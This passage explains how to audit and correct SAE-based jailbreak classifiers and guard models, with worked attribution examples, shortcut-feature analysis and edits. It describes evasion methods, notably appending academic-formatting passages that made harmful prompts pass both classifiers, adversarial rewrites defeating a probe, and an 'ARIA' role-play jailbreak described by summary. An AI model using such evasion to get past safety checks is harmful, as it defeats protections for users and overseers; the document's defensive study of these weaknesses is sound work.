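| Role-play | 2.0 | 1.1 | +2.2 | 0.4 | +1.76 |
| Hazardous chemistry | 1.5 | 1.2 | +1.8 | 0.1 | +1.68 |
| Request for steps | 2.0 | 0.25 | +0.5 | 1.6 | +0.10 |
| Teaching context | 4.0 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.70 |

The score is −2.0 + 2.2 + 1.8 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 1.7, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.85. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the prompt. The request for steps hardly matters when measured against the harmless average, because many harmless prompts ask for steps too.

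Without the role-play feature, the score is −0.5 and the probability is 0.38, so the prompt passes. It also passes without the hazardous chemistry feature, with a score of −0.1 and a probability of 0.48, so both features were needed to flag it. An auditor who blames role-play is relying on a judgement as well as the scores, namely that a jailbreak classifier has good reason to react to hazardous chemistry, while role-play is harmless in itself.

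Feature contributions add up to the score, not the probability. Here, removing a contribution of 2.2 lowers the probability from 0.85 to 0.38. On a prompt with a score of 6.0, the same subtraction lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.978, and the classifier still flags the prompt.

#### Tracing a feature to its token

If the classifier uses maximum pooling, the auditor can look up the token where the role-play feature peaked. Its value might be 0.6 on "Pretend", 1.1 on "are", 2.0 on "inspector" and below 0.3 on every later token. The 2.0 in the table then comes from "inspector".

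The feature's activation at "inspector" also depends on the preceding words, "Pretend you are a lab safety", so the word itself isn't necessarily the cause. Rewriting the prompt can test this. If the feature falls to zero in "A lab safety inspector is visiting. Explain to my class…", it responds to the role-play instruction rather than the job title. The rewritten prompt may not score exactly −0.5, because the new wording can also change other features.

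Last-token pooling uses only a feature's value at the final token, so the auditor cannot find the relevant words by looking up where the feature peaked. The auditor has to trace the value back through the language model's earlier layers to the words with one of the gradient methods used for guard models.

#### Adding up contributions by group

The features for hazardous chemistry and the request for steps concern what the teacher wants to know, and together they contribute +2.3. The features for role-play and teaching context concern how the teacher frames the request, and they contribute 2.2 − 0.8 = +1.4. These totals make framing look less important than content, although role-play makes the largest single contribution. The negative contribution from teaching context partly cancels the positive one from role-play, so an auditor should list positive and negative contributions separately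 for each group.

### Most active and most influential

The most active feature in the teacher's prompt is teaching context, with an activation of 4.0, but it lowered the score. Ranking features by activation would therefore put the one feature that made a flag less likely at the top of the explanation.

Fomin gives a real example. He asked his feature classifier for Llama-3.1-8B to score a prompt that tells the model to play ARIA, an AI from a parallel universe without restrictions, and to describe how to synthesise energetic materials. The classifier gave it a probability of 0.896. These are the ten features he lists as contributing most:

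| Label | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic role-play | 1.62 | 9.84 | +15.89 |
| Harmful AI responses | 0.77 | 17.55 | +13.44 |
| Non-English or encoded text | 6.09 | 1.77 | +10.79 |
| Dual-mode jailbreaks | 1.00 | 4.04 | +4.05 |
| Chemicals and explosives | 0.98 | 3.22 | +3.16 |
| Robot or persona role-play | 1.05 | 2.88 | +3.01 |
| "Ignore safety" | 0.64 | 3.88 | +2.50 |
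| Inappropriate content with minors | 0.38 | 5.97 | +2.29 |
| Garbled characters | 1.18 | 1.92 | +2.27 |
| Multilingual text | 0.94 | 2.40 | +2.27 |

The most active feature ranks third by contribution. The feature for harmful AI responses ranks second, although seven of the other nine features are more active.

Fomin reads the list as evidence that the classifier recognised several signs of an attack, including the role-play and the dangerous request. The sizes of the contributions suggest a less reassuring interpretation, because the three role-play features (toxic role-play, dual-mode jailbreaks and persona role-play) contribute a total of 22.95, about seven times as much as the feature for chemicals and explosives. Another 15.33 comes from features labelled as encoded, garbled or multilingual text, even though the prompt is in ordinary English. Either those labels are wrong or the classifier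 is responding to something unrelated to the attack.

The ten contributions also add up to 59.7, while a probability of 0.896 corresponds to a score of only 2.15. The constant and the features outside the table must therefore subtract about 57.5, but the table doesn't show what those features are. Each of the ten contributions is larger than 2.15, so setting any one of them to zero would have reversed the verdict. At least ten features can therefore each be correctly described as having caused the flag for this prompt.

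Fomin cautions that such contributions are not causal interventions on the language model. They show exactly how the classifier reached its score, but not whether Llama would have answered the request. He also proposes scaling each contribution by how stable the feature's weight is across training datasets, which addresses the separate question of whether the feature should have that influence.

### Splitting a dense probe's score

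A dense probe has no weights on features, but an auditor can still divide its score among them, because the probe and the SAE's decoder are both linear. Multiplying the activation h = b_dec + Σ z_j d_j + ε by the probe's weights gives

w · h = w · b_dec + Σ z_j (w · d_j) + w · ε

and adding the probe's own constant b gives the score. The contribution of feature j is z_j (w · d_j). The number w · d_j acts as the feature's implied weight, the amount by which the score rises when the feature rises by 1. The auditor can compute the implied weights of all features once, by multiplying w by the decoder matrix, and reuse them for every prompt.

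The term w · b_dec is the same for every prompt, so it works like part of b. The last term, w · ε, comes from whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. For example, suppose b and w · b_dec add up to −1.5, and on one prompt the features contribute +1.2 and the error term +1.9. The score is 1.6, and the probe flags the prompt with a probability of 0.83. Without the error term, the score would be −0.3 and the prompt would pass. Even if every label and contribution is correct, the named features alone would not have produced the flag, and an engineer who edited the probe based on them would be addressing the smaller of the two contributions.

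Even when the SAE reconstructs the activation h well, the error term ε can change the score by as much as the length of w times the length of ε. For example, if h has a length of 50, ε a length of 1 and w a length of 5, the SAE misses only 0.04% of the squared length of h, but the error can still change the score by up to 5.

A large w · ε matters most when it varies across prompts. If it is about +1.9 on every prompt, it acts as a constant and cannot explain why the probe flagged one prompt and passed another. The auditor should therefore subtract its average on harmless prompts, as with the features. If the difference is still large, the decision was mostly caused by something outside the named features, and the auditor should report that share in the explanation.

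An auditor can check the reconstruction ĥ over many prompts by substituting it for h and measuring how often the verdict stays the same. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, call this share recovery accuracy. It can be misleadingly high when a classifier rarely flags anything. If a probe flags 1% of traffic, a reconstruction that never triggers a flag still agrees with it 99% of the time, so the auditor should calculate the share separately for flagged prompts.

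### InterpGuard

InterpGuard, the two-stage system from *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, first flags prompts with a dense probe, which reaches an AUC of 0.957 on held-out jailbreak datasets. For each flagged prompt, the system then runs the SAE, takes the most active features and looks up their labels on Neuronpedia, but it does not calculate how much each one contributed to the probe's score. For 98% of harmful samples, at least one of the top ten features represents a safety concept.

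This procedure never uses w, so the features it lists describe only the prompt. If an operator replaced the probe with one that flags any prompt written in French, a French jailbreak that both probes flagged would get the same ten features as its explanation. The 98% figure shows that harmful prompts activate features with safety-related labels, which would be true even if no classifier existed.

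The 98% figure also covers only harmful samples, while the decisions that most need explaining are often false positives. The chemistry teacher's prompt would have a safety concept in its top ten too. Safety labels can be very common. In *ConceptGuard* (2025), nearly every meaningful feature fell under illegal and dangerous activities. Without the same rate for harmless prompts, we can't tell how well the features distinguish them from attacks.

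InterpGuard could explain its probe's decisions with a small change. It already has the feature values, so it could rank the features by z_j (w · d_j) and print w · ε next to them. Testing how often the ten largest contributions include a feature whose removal reverses the verdict would then be more informative than the 98% figure.

### Guard models

For an SAE on an early or middle layer of a guard model, no such sum exists. The score is a function of all the feature values at once:

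s(z) = g(b_dec + Σ z_j d_j + ε)

Here g stands for the remaining layers, and ε stays fixed while the auditor changes the features. If the guard model answers with the word "safe" or "unsafe", s can be the difference between the two words' logits, which are the raw scores the model converts into probabilities. An auditor can estimate each feature's effect on s in three ways.

Gradient times activation multiplies the feature's value by the slope of the score:

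z_j · ∂s/∂z_j

The slope measures how fast the score changes when the feature changes slightly, and the multiplication assumes that this rate stays constant as the feature falls to zero. On a linear classifier the slope is w_j, so the result is the ordinary contribution. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the values for all features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, researchers used this method to search the 131,072 features of an SAE for GPT-2. They wrote a prompt, chose possible next words for the model to favour or avoid, and sorted the features by their estimated effect on that preference. They then tested some features directly. Forcing a profanity feature to negative values made the model's output much less profane.

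Integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline z′ to the actual values z. The baseline can be zero for every feature or the average harmless prompt:

(z_j − z′_j) · ∫ ∂s/∂z_j (z′ + α(z − z′)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

In practice, a program averages the slope at a few dozen points. The results for all features add up to the whole difference in score, s(z) − s(z′).

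Direct ablation sets one feature to zero, runs the remaining layers again and compares the scores:

s(z) − s(z with z_j = 0)

This measures the effect of the change instead of estimating it, but it takes a separate run for every feature.

#### When the methods disagree

On a linear classifier with a baseline of zero, all three methods give w_j z_j. Three small nonlinear functions of two features, a and b, show how they come apart. The last three columns give the effect that each method assigns to a:

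| Score | Values | Gradient times activation | Integrated gradients | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b, but never above 3 | a = 3, b = 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| a · b | a = 2, b = 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 · (a − 1), but never below 0 | a = 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, either feature alone is enough to reach the maximum score. Lowering a slightly or removing it completely doesn't change the score, so two of the methods give it no influence. The same is true of the other feature, but removing both lowers the score from 3 to 0. A guard model could behave like this on a prompt that contains both a role-play template and an instruction to ignore earlier rules, if either one is enough for the model to classify the prompt as a jailbreak.

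In the second row, the score depends on both features being present. Removing either one lowers the score by 6, so the separate effects add up to 12, twice the actual score. Integrated gradients splits the score equally between them. In the third row, the feature has an effect only above 1, and gradient times activation wrongly applies the slope above 1 all the way down to zero.

An auditor can use gradients to shortlist features, then ablate them, first individually and then in groups. A zero gradient isn't enough reason to exclude a feature, as the first row shows, so integrated gradients is a useful second screen.

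Ablation has its own weakness, since an activation with one feature removed may be unlike any that the model computes from real text. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, avoid zero as a reference. They start with a jailbreak that a chat model answered and the plain version of the same request, which it refused. After matching the tokens of the two prompts, they estimate the effect of changing the jailbreak's activation along one decoder direction v until it agrees with the plain request:

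(gradient · v) × ((h_plain − h_jailbreak) · v)

Kumar and Ahuja estimate the effect of each change from the gradient of the difference between the model's predictions for the two prompts. They make the one change with the best estimated effect, compute the gradients again, and repeat until the model refuses. On a Llama chat model this took six changes on average, while earlier methods generally failed even after 20. The earlier methods averaged their estimates over tokens and chose all the changes at once, which ignores the kind of interaction shown in the table's first two rows. Kumar and Ahuja found that their estimates were close to the measured effects except in the first few layers.

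An existing method explains why a chat model failed to refuse. An auditor could adapt it to a guard model by pairing a false positive with a similar prompt that passed, then changing one feature at a time until the verdict changes. The result would be a short list of changes that together reverse the decision.

### Influential concepts in text classifiers

In an ablation study of text classifiers, Le Bail and colleagues adapted seven language models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, to four tasks: sorting news stories by topic, judging film reviews, judging the sentiment of tweets, and detecting offensive tweets. They extracted 20 concepts from a late layer of each classifier, removed the concepts one at a time, and counted how often the label changed.

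A feature's flip rate depends on which prompts are counted. If a feature for nerve agents fires on 1% of prompts and removing it changes half of those verdicts, its flip rate is 0.5% over all prompts and 50% over the prompts on which it fires. Le Bail and colleagues use the second figure because the first makes rare features look unimportant. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* measures a feature's influence on a chat model in a similar way. It takes the refused prompts on which the feature is active and reports the share that the model answers when the feature is set to zero.

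Le Bail and colleagues compared an ordinary SAE with their own version, ClassifSAE. It trains the SAE together with a small classifier that has to reproduce the language model's labels from a subset of the features, and it penalises features that fire on more than 10% of inputs. They also tested HI-Concept, an earlier method that trains its concepts to have a large effect on the prediction. These are the average flip rates over the four tasks for four of the seven models:

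| Classifier | Ordinary SAE | ClassifSAE | HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.0% | 9.9% | 29.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 4.3% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-J | 9.0% | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 17.6% | 7.3% |

The advantage of ClassifSAE is less clear on offensive tweets, the task closest to jailbreak detection. Its flip rate was higher than the ordinary SAE's on four models and lower on the other three, including Llama (10.8% versus 18.9%).

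A concept can have a high flip rate without being informative. HI-Concept reached its highest rate, 81%, on news stories with the model DeBERTa. In that test, its concepts fired on an average of 26% of stories. Each of the four topics makes up about the same share, so many of the concepts may represent little more than "sport" or "business". Le Bail and colleagues found that ClassifSAE's concepts were more coherent, and concluded that no current method fully combines influence with readability.

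The low rates for SAE features are also hard to interpret. Even at 17.6%, removing an active feature left the label unchanged more than four times out of five. One likely reason is that the features are redundant. In a further test on Pythia-1B and news stories, Le Bail and colleagues assigned each feature to the topic on which it was most active, then removed a growing share of each topic's features. Accuracy at first fell less with the ordinary SAE than with ClassifSAE, and the drops became similar only when all of a topic's features were removed. They attribute this to features that fire together on any story about the topic, so the remaining ones still provide the evidence.

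The ablations also start from the SAE's reconstruction rather than the original activation. For the ordinary SAE on Llama, recovery accuracy was 88.9%, so the reconstruction alone changed the label on about one input in nine, before any feature was removed. An auditor can avoid this by subtracting the feature's contribution, z_j d_j, from the original activation, which preserves the error term (the part the SAE fails to reconstruct).

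Breuer, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) applied SAEs to classifiers fine-tuned to detect hate speech and deepfakes, a setting closer to that of guard models. They obtained meaningful explanations but reported critical challenges in using SAEs for security.

Le Bail and colleagues also traced one mistake from the label back to the words. A news story reported that Lithuania had beaten the United States at Olympic basketball, and Pythia-1B classified it as world news instead of sport. Three ClassifSAE features were active. Two were associated with sport, and the third, which had a high value, was associated with world events. To estimate how much each word contributed to each feature's value, the researchers applied integrated gradients to the model's input vectors and added up the results for each word. The world events feature had responded strongly to "(AFP) AFP", the marker of a news agency,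 probably because that marker often appears in world news. The researchers warn that these word-level results are noisy and often spread over many words. Deleting the agency's name and running the classifier again would show whether the name had changed the label.

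## Finding features the classifier should not rely on

Feature contributions on one prompt can explain one mistake, but a single mistake is a weak reason to change a classifier. An auditor needs to know whether the same feature misleads the classifier on many prompts. Shortcut features are the most likely to do this, because they predict the right answer in the training data for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere.

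### Comparing errors with correct decisions

The auditor first collects harmless prompts that the classifier flagged and jailbreaks that it passed, then checks their labels by hand, because some apparent classifier errors are errors in the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed this problem in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences that activated it but were labelled grammatical turned out to be ungrammatical. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels.

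The next step is to compare average contributions. For false positives, the natural comparison is with harmless prompts that passed, because both groups have the same correct answer:

D_j = (average c_j on false positives) − (average c_j on harmless prompts that passed)

A fixed baseline would cancel out in the subtraction, so the simple contribution c_j = w_j z_j is enough. Added up over all features, the differences equal the gap between the two groups' average scores. With invented numbers, four of the rows might look like this:

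| Feature | False positives | Harmless prompts that passed | Difference | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | +1.30 | +0.20 | +1.10 | +1.60 |
| Hazardous chemistry | +0.90 | +0.10 | +0.80 | +1.10 |
| Email disclaimers | +0.75 | +0.05 | +0.70 | +0.08 |
| Request for steps | +0.45 | +0.40 | +0.05 | +0.50 |

Role-play has the largest difference, but that alone doesn't show that the classifier should ignore it. False positives are harmless prompts with high scores, so most features with positive weights will contribute more to them than to the prompts that passed. The last column is more informative because it shows how much each feature contributes to the scores of real jailbreaks. Role-play and hazardous chemistry contribute a lot to these too, so relying on them is partly justified. Email disclaimers add 0.75 to the scores of false positives and almost nothing to those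 of jailbreaks. A classifier could learn to give email disclaimers a positive weight if most of the emails in its training data contained hidden instructions.

Averages can hide a rare but severe problem. A feature that fires on 5% of the false positives and adds 6.0 to the classifier's score each time averages only 0.30 across all of them, although it probably caused most of the errors where it fired. The auditor should therefore also list how often each feature fires and how much it adds when it does.

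Missed jailbreaks need to be compared with jailbreaks the classifier caught. If a feature with a negative weight fired more often on the missed ones, the classifier may be treating something in them as a sign of harmlessness. If a feature with a positive weight fired less often on them, the classifier more likely lacked evidence of a jailbreak, for instance because the attack disguised its topic.

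With so many features, some differences will be large by chance. Among 100,000 features that had nothing to do with the errors, about 1,000 would pass a significance test at the 1% level. To guard against this, the auditor can search for differences in half of the errors and keep only those that recur in the other half. The auditor then reads the prompts behind the largest remaining differences, because a feature's label may be wrong. For example, the feature labeled as email disclaimers might fire on any block of legal text.

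At this point the auditor has only a correlation. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) shows how to test whether a text classifier relies on a pattern that correlates with a label, though it doesn't use SAEs. For example, in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the odds that the two sentences contradict each other are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. That correlation in the data doesn't show whether a classifier trained on MNLI uses the word.

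To test whether a classifier relied on a pattern, the researchers had GPT-4o make small edits that removed the pattern but kept the relationship between the sentences. A program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and another language model confirmed that the meaning was preserved. The researchers then measured how far the edit lowered the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern. Of ten patterns, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, although both were trained on the same data. In a similar test on sentiment classification, the classifier relied on none of the patterns.

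An auditor of a jailbreak classifier can test the disclaimer's effect by removing it from false positives and adding it to harmless prompts that the classifier did not flag. Some prompts should get unrelated text of the same length instead, since any extra text may change the score.

The error comparison finds only shortcuts that cause mistakes on the prompts the auditor collected. If those prompts come from the same sources as the training data, a shortcut will mostly produce correct answers and may never show up among the errors. In that case, the auditor can start from the classifier's largest weights instead.

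### Academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness

Bricken and colleagues used the weights of their classifiers for prompts about biological weapons to find the most important features, then read the examples that activated them. When they trained on synthetic prompts, one feature often received a large negative weight, so it counted strongly towards "harmless". It fired on instructions about formatting academic publications, which have no obvious bearing on whether a request is dangerous.

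The feature was active on 10% to 15% of the examples in three synthetic datasets, and a strong majority of its activity was on harmless examples. One of these datasets came from the same distribution as the training data.

A small calculation shows why training would give such a feature a large weight. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, and that the feature fires on 120 prompts, of which 20 are harmful. The odds of harm are 20 to 100, or 0.2, when the feature fires, and 480 to 400, or 1.2, when it doesn't. A logistic regression whose only input was whether the feature fired would give it a weight of

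ln(0.2 / 1.2) = −1.79

The correlation is real in this data, so using it makes the classifier more accurate there.

To test whether the rule would also apply to dangerous requests, Bricken and colleagues compiled three short passages that strongly activated the feature. They added each passage to 300 harmful prompts chosen at random from the training data, producing 900 variants. The feature classifier and the dense probe had both given the original prompts high probabilities of harm. Although the formatting did not make the requests safer, both classified nearly all the variants as harmless.

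The prompts came from the training data, so unfamiliar requests can't explain the failure. The dense probe result is more useful in practice. The probe had learned much the same rule from the same data, so an operator who runs a dense probe could train a feature classifier on that data, use it to find suspicious patterns, and test them on the probe.

For comparison, Bricken and colleagues built another attack from raw activations. They found the coordinates with the largest weights in the dense probe and read the examples on which those coordinates were highest. Several of the examples associated with "harmless" contained polite thanks. Adding thanks to the harmful prompts worked far less well than the earlier attack, and both classifiers still flagged the vast majority.

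This control was weak because a single coordinate poorly predicts a dense probe's decision. A fairer control would score ordinary text with the whole probe and look for what the lowest-scoring passages have in common. The expressions of thanks were also shorter than the formatting passages, so the two attacks differed in length as well as content.

The experiment also doesn't show that the one feature caused the whole shift, because text about academic publishing probably activates several related features. For the feature classifier, an auditor can find out which features were responsible by comparing each feature's contribution before and after the addition. Maximum pooling makes the comparison easier. A language model processes text from left to right, so text added at the end doesn't change the feature values on earlier words. The evidence of harm therefore remains in the pooled values,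 and the score can fall only if the added text raises the values of features with negative weights.

### Weights that depend on one dataset

Reading examples takes time, and it depends on the auditor's sense of what is irrelevant. Fomin looks for shortcuts with a retention score that needs no labels for the features. It uses the same refitting as leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing but measures how each weight changes instead of how accuracy changes:

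r_j = min over i of w_j(without dataset i) / w_j

Here w_j is the weight of feature j when the classifier trains on all the datasets, and w_j(without dataset i) is its weight when dataset i is left out. Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.80 on the full data, 0.78 without a dataset of emails, 0.84 without one of role-play prompts, and 0.02 without one of password attacks. Dividing the last three weights by 0.80 gives ratios of 0.975, 1.05 and 0.025. The retention score is therefore 0.025, which shows that almost all of the feature's weight depended on the password attacks.

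Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its score is 0.5 or lower. A negative ratio means that the weight changed sign. On Llama-3.1-8B, this happened in at least one refit for 21 of the 200 features with the largest weights.

His datasets are easy to tell apart, which makes such shortcuts easy to learn. A classifier he trained to predict a prompt's source from its SAE features was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

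This audit refits the classifier once for each of the 18 datasets. The auditor uses the refitted copies only for measurement, and the deployed classifier stays fixed. Each refit takes minutes for a logistic regression, but fine-tuning a guard model 18 times could take too much compute. The auditor also needs the original training data, sorted by source, so an outsider who has only the weights cannot compute the score.

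#### How many features are shortcuts

Fomin found that 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%), as were 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). On Gemma, the classifier was still more accurate with features than with raw activations under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation.

The percentage of features that are shortcuts depends heavily on the settings. On Llama, it is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. With the cut-off at 0.5, it rises from 25% of the top 20 features to 43% of the top 200. Fomin found about 30% with features from the end of the user's message and 46% with features from the last token of the formatted prompt, which gave a higher average AUC.

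Taking the minimum of 18 ratios explains part of this sensitivity. Suppose the ratios for an ordinary feature vary randomly around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.16, the average variation Fomin reports for the weights. The smallest of the 18 will then be about 0.71 on average. More than 40% of such features would count as shortcuts with a cut-off of 0.7, but fewer than 2% with a cut-off of 0.5. An auditor can check for this effect by leaving out random sets of prompts, each as large as one of the datasets, and seeing how far the scores fall.

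A low score shows that a weight depends on one dataset, which isn't always a fault. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama came from Mosscap, the password-extraction set. All of its prompts are malicious and share one system prompt, which contains a secret word. A feature that responds to that system prompt is a real shortcut, because the classifier would also give a higher score to a harmless question asked under it. But a feature that responds to attempts to extract a password could also lose its weight, because the other datasets contain so few of them. Someone has to read the examples to tell these cases apart.

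The score can also miss shortcuts that several datasets share. Anthropic's academic formatting feature was active in three synthetic datasets. If a classifier had trained on all three, leaving out any one of them would probably have changed the feature's weight very little, so its retention score would have been close to 1.

#### Shortcuts that a firing-rate check misses

A quicker check needs no refitting. The auditor divides the share of malicious prompts on which a feature fires by the share of harmless prompts on which it fires. A ratio near 1 means that the feature hardly separates the two classes, so a large weight on it is suspicious. Fomin compared this ratio with retention for the top 50 features on Llama:

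| | Firing ratio below 1.5 | Firing ratio of 1.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 8 | 6 |
| Stable | 13 | 23 |

He calls the eight shortcuts with a low ratio pure dataset shortcuts. They indicate where a prompt comes from, as a feature for email formatting might. The six with a high ratio are context-dependent shortcuts. They fire in many datasets, and more often on malicious prompts overall, so the ratio makes them look useful. But their connection with malicious prompts depends on which datasets are included.

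For example, suppose that dataset A contains 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless prompts, and that the other datasets together contain the same numbers. In A, a feature fires on 600 malicious prompts and no harmless ones, and in the other datasets it fires on 200 of each. Overall, it fires on 40% of malicious prompts and 10% of harmless ones, a ratio of 4. Without A, it fires on 20% of both, and the ratio is 1. One of the six real features had a high firing ratio but kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out the Jayavibhav dataset.

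The quick check also raises false alarms, since only eight of the 21 features it flags are shortcuts. A low ratio is ambiguous too. A feature that fires equally often on both classes has a ratio of 1, while one that fires ten times as often on harmless prompts has a ratio of 0.1 and may be a strong sign of harmlessness. The number of shortcuts of each type also depends on the dividing line. If it is 1.0 instead of 1.5, 11 of the 14 shortcuts are context-dependent, and if it is 2.0, only one is.

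#### Weighting explanations by retention

Fomin also uses retention to change the explanations of individual decisions. He multiplies each contribution by the feature's retention score:

z_j · w_j · r_j

In the chemistry teacher's prompt, role-play contributed +2.2 and hazardous chemistry +1.8. If their retention scores were 0.3 and 0.9, the weighted contributions would be +0.66 and +1.62, and hazardous chemistry would move to the top of the list.

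The weighting changed the top 20 features for 98.1% of 1,000 sampled prompts. A high percentage is unsurprising because replacing a single feature counts as a change, and a list of 20 would contain five or six shortcuts if 28% of its features were shortcuts. The features that dropped out had an average retention of 0.265, compared with 0.990 for their replacements, but the weighting itself favours features with high retention. Nobody has checked whether people find the new explanations more accurate or more useful, which Fomin leaves to later work.

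The weighting has a more basic drawback for an audit, which is that it moves unreliable features down the list. If the classifier flagged the teacher's prompt because of an unreliable role-play feature, the auditor needs to know that. The weighted contributions also no longer add up to the score.

Keeping the ordinary contributions and printing r_j next to them is better. The auditor can then sum c_j (1 − r_j) over the features that raised the score, as a rough measure of how much of the score depends on unstable weights. For role-play and hazardous chemistry, this gives 2.2 · 0.7 + 1.8 · 0.1 = 1.72, slightly more than the prompt's total score of 1.7.

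### What an auditor can find without an SAE

Some tests can reveal that a probe relies on the wrong thing without using any features. One of the cheapest needs only two collections of harmless prompts. Neither contains attacks, so a probe that responds only to harm should rank them about equally, with an AUC near 0.5. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran this test on two dense probes for Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model:

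| Test | Early-layer probe | Middle-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, harmful against harmless prompts from one benchmark | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| AUC, one harmless collection against another | 0.866 | 0.792 |
| Harmless benchmark prompts blocked | 7% | 26% |

The early-layer probe separated the two harmless collections better than it separated harmful from harmless prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the probe is largely a topic detector. The AUC shows that something other than harm strongly influences the score, but it can't show on its own whether that is topic, length or format.

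The middle-layer probe's result is harder to interpret because the probe detects harm well, yet its score of 0.792 is also far from 0.5. If one collection contains more borderline requests than the other, a good detector may legitimately rank that collection higher. An auditor should therefore choose two collections that are equally far from anything dangerous.

The share of harmless prompts a probe blocks at a given threshold also depends on the collection. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set both probes to block about 1% of a collection of general instructions. At the same threshold, the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in the benchmark and 15% of another set designed to reveal unnecessary refusals. A probe that does well on the two-corpora test may also still fail under attack. When an attacker rewrote 300 harmful prompts to evade the middle-layer probe, it blocked none of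 them.

Fomin measured a similar problem in the weights of his dense probe. The 16 directions in activation space that best identify which dataset a prompt came from accounted for 9.2% of the probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for random sets of 16 directions. The probe therefore responds to directions that also identify a prompt's source, but an auditor can't tell from this measurement what those directions represent.

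Rewriting prompts can narrow the search to particular patterns. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset. They then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of the harmful prompts with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewrites, depending on the model and datasets.

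Phrasing was part of the cause. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B passed only 20.6% of the harmless rewrites of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, but passed 96.0% after GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites to change their instruction patterns. Alarming words also misled the probes. Wang and colleagues found false positive rates of 40% to 80% on safe prompts such as a question about killing a Python process.

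These probes were especially likely to learn shortcuts because, with one harmful and one harmless dataset, any consistent difference in style predicts the label. Even a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on test prompts from the same datasets. That result doesn't prove that the probes used wording. The rewrites are stronger evidence because they measure the effect of changing the prompts, but they don't isolate the exact pattern, since a paraphrase may change length and vocabulary as well as sentence structure.

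An auditor can also run a probe over ordinary text and read the passages with the most extreme scores. Kantamneni and colleagues compared this method with an SAE on a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. One SAE feature separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written texts ended more often in a full stop, and the human ones more often in a space. A logistic regression on raw activations, run over 2.8 million tokens of general text, was also most active on punctuation, so the SAE wasn't needed to find this.

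Kantamneni and colleagues still see two advantages in an SAE. Tools for labelling its features already exist, and a classifier built on them splits its decision into many separate patterns, while the highest-scoring passages from a dense probe may show only the strongest pattern. If a probe relied heavily on punctuation and less on academic formatting, for example, those passages could reveal only the punctuation.

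*UNMASK* instead has a language model read batches of training examples and propose a range of candidate patterns. Each pattern must be a rule that one line of code can check. Such rules can detect a word or punctuation mark more easily than an academic tone, which a sparse autoencoder feature may capture even when no fixed set of words defines it.

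## Correcting a failure without retraining

Once an auditor has traced a group of errors to one feature, an engineer can try to stop the classifier from relying on it. In a linear feature classifier, this means changing one term of the score. The change affects every prompt on which the feature fires, including jailbreaks that the classifier caught because of that feature.

### Four edits to a feature classifier

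The simplest edit sets the feature's weight w_j to zero, which removes its contribution to every prompt's score. A milder edit replaces the feature's value with its average on harmless prompts, z̄_j. The feature then adds the same constant, w_j z̄_j, to every score, even on prompts where it never fired, so it no longer helps separate one prompt from another. The average score of harmless prompts stays the same.

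An engineer can also keep the weights and cap the total that a group of features G may add:

capped contribution = min(C, Σ c_j over all j in G)

A cap suits families of similar features, such as the three role-play features in Fomin's ARIA prompt. It limits large contributions and leaves small ones unchanged.

The fourth edit is to add a rule that combines features, such as ignoring the role-play feature whenever the teaching context feature is above 3.0. The rule makes the classifier nonlinear, so an explanation of its score must also include which rules applied.

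The chemistry teacher's role-play prompt scored 1.7, and the role-play feature contributed 2.2 of that. Suppose two attacks contain role-play at the same strength. One openly asks how to make a toxic gas. Its hazardous chemistry feature is at 2.5 and its request for steps at 3.0, so its score is

−2.0 + 2.2 + 3.0 + 0.75 = 3.95

The other attack hides its aim behind vague wording. Hazardous chemistry reaches only 1.0 and the request for steps 2.0:

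−2.0 + 2.2 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.9

The classifier flags any score above zero, so it flags all three prompts. The edits change the scores as follows:

| Change | Teacher | Open attack | Disguised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7, flag | 3.95, flag | 1.9, flag |
| Set the role-play weight to zero | −0.5, pass | 1.75, flag | −0.3, pass |
| Replace role-play by its harmless average (0.4) | −0.06, pass | 2.19, flag | 0.14, flag |
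| Cap role-play's contribution at 0.4 | −0.1, pass | 2.15, flag | 0.1, flag |
| Ignore role-play if teaching context is above 3.0 | −0.5, pass | 3.95, flag | 1.9, flag |
| No edit, but flag only scores above 1.8 | 1.7, pass | 3.95, flag | 1.9, flag |

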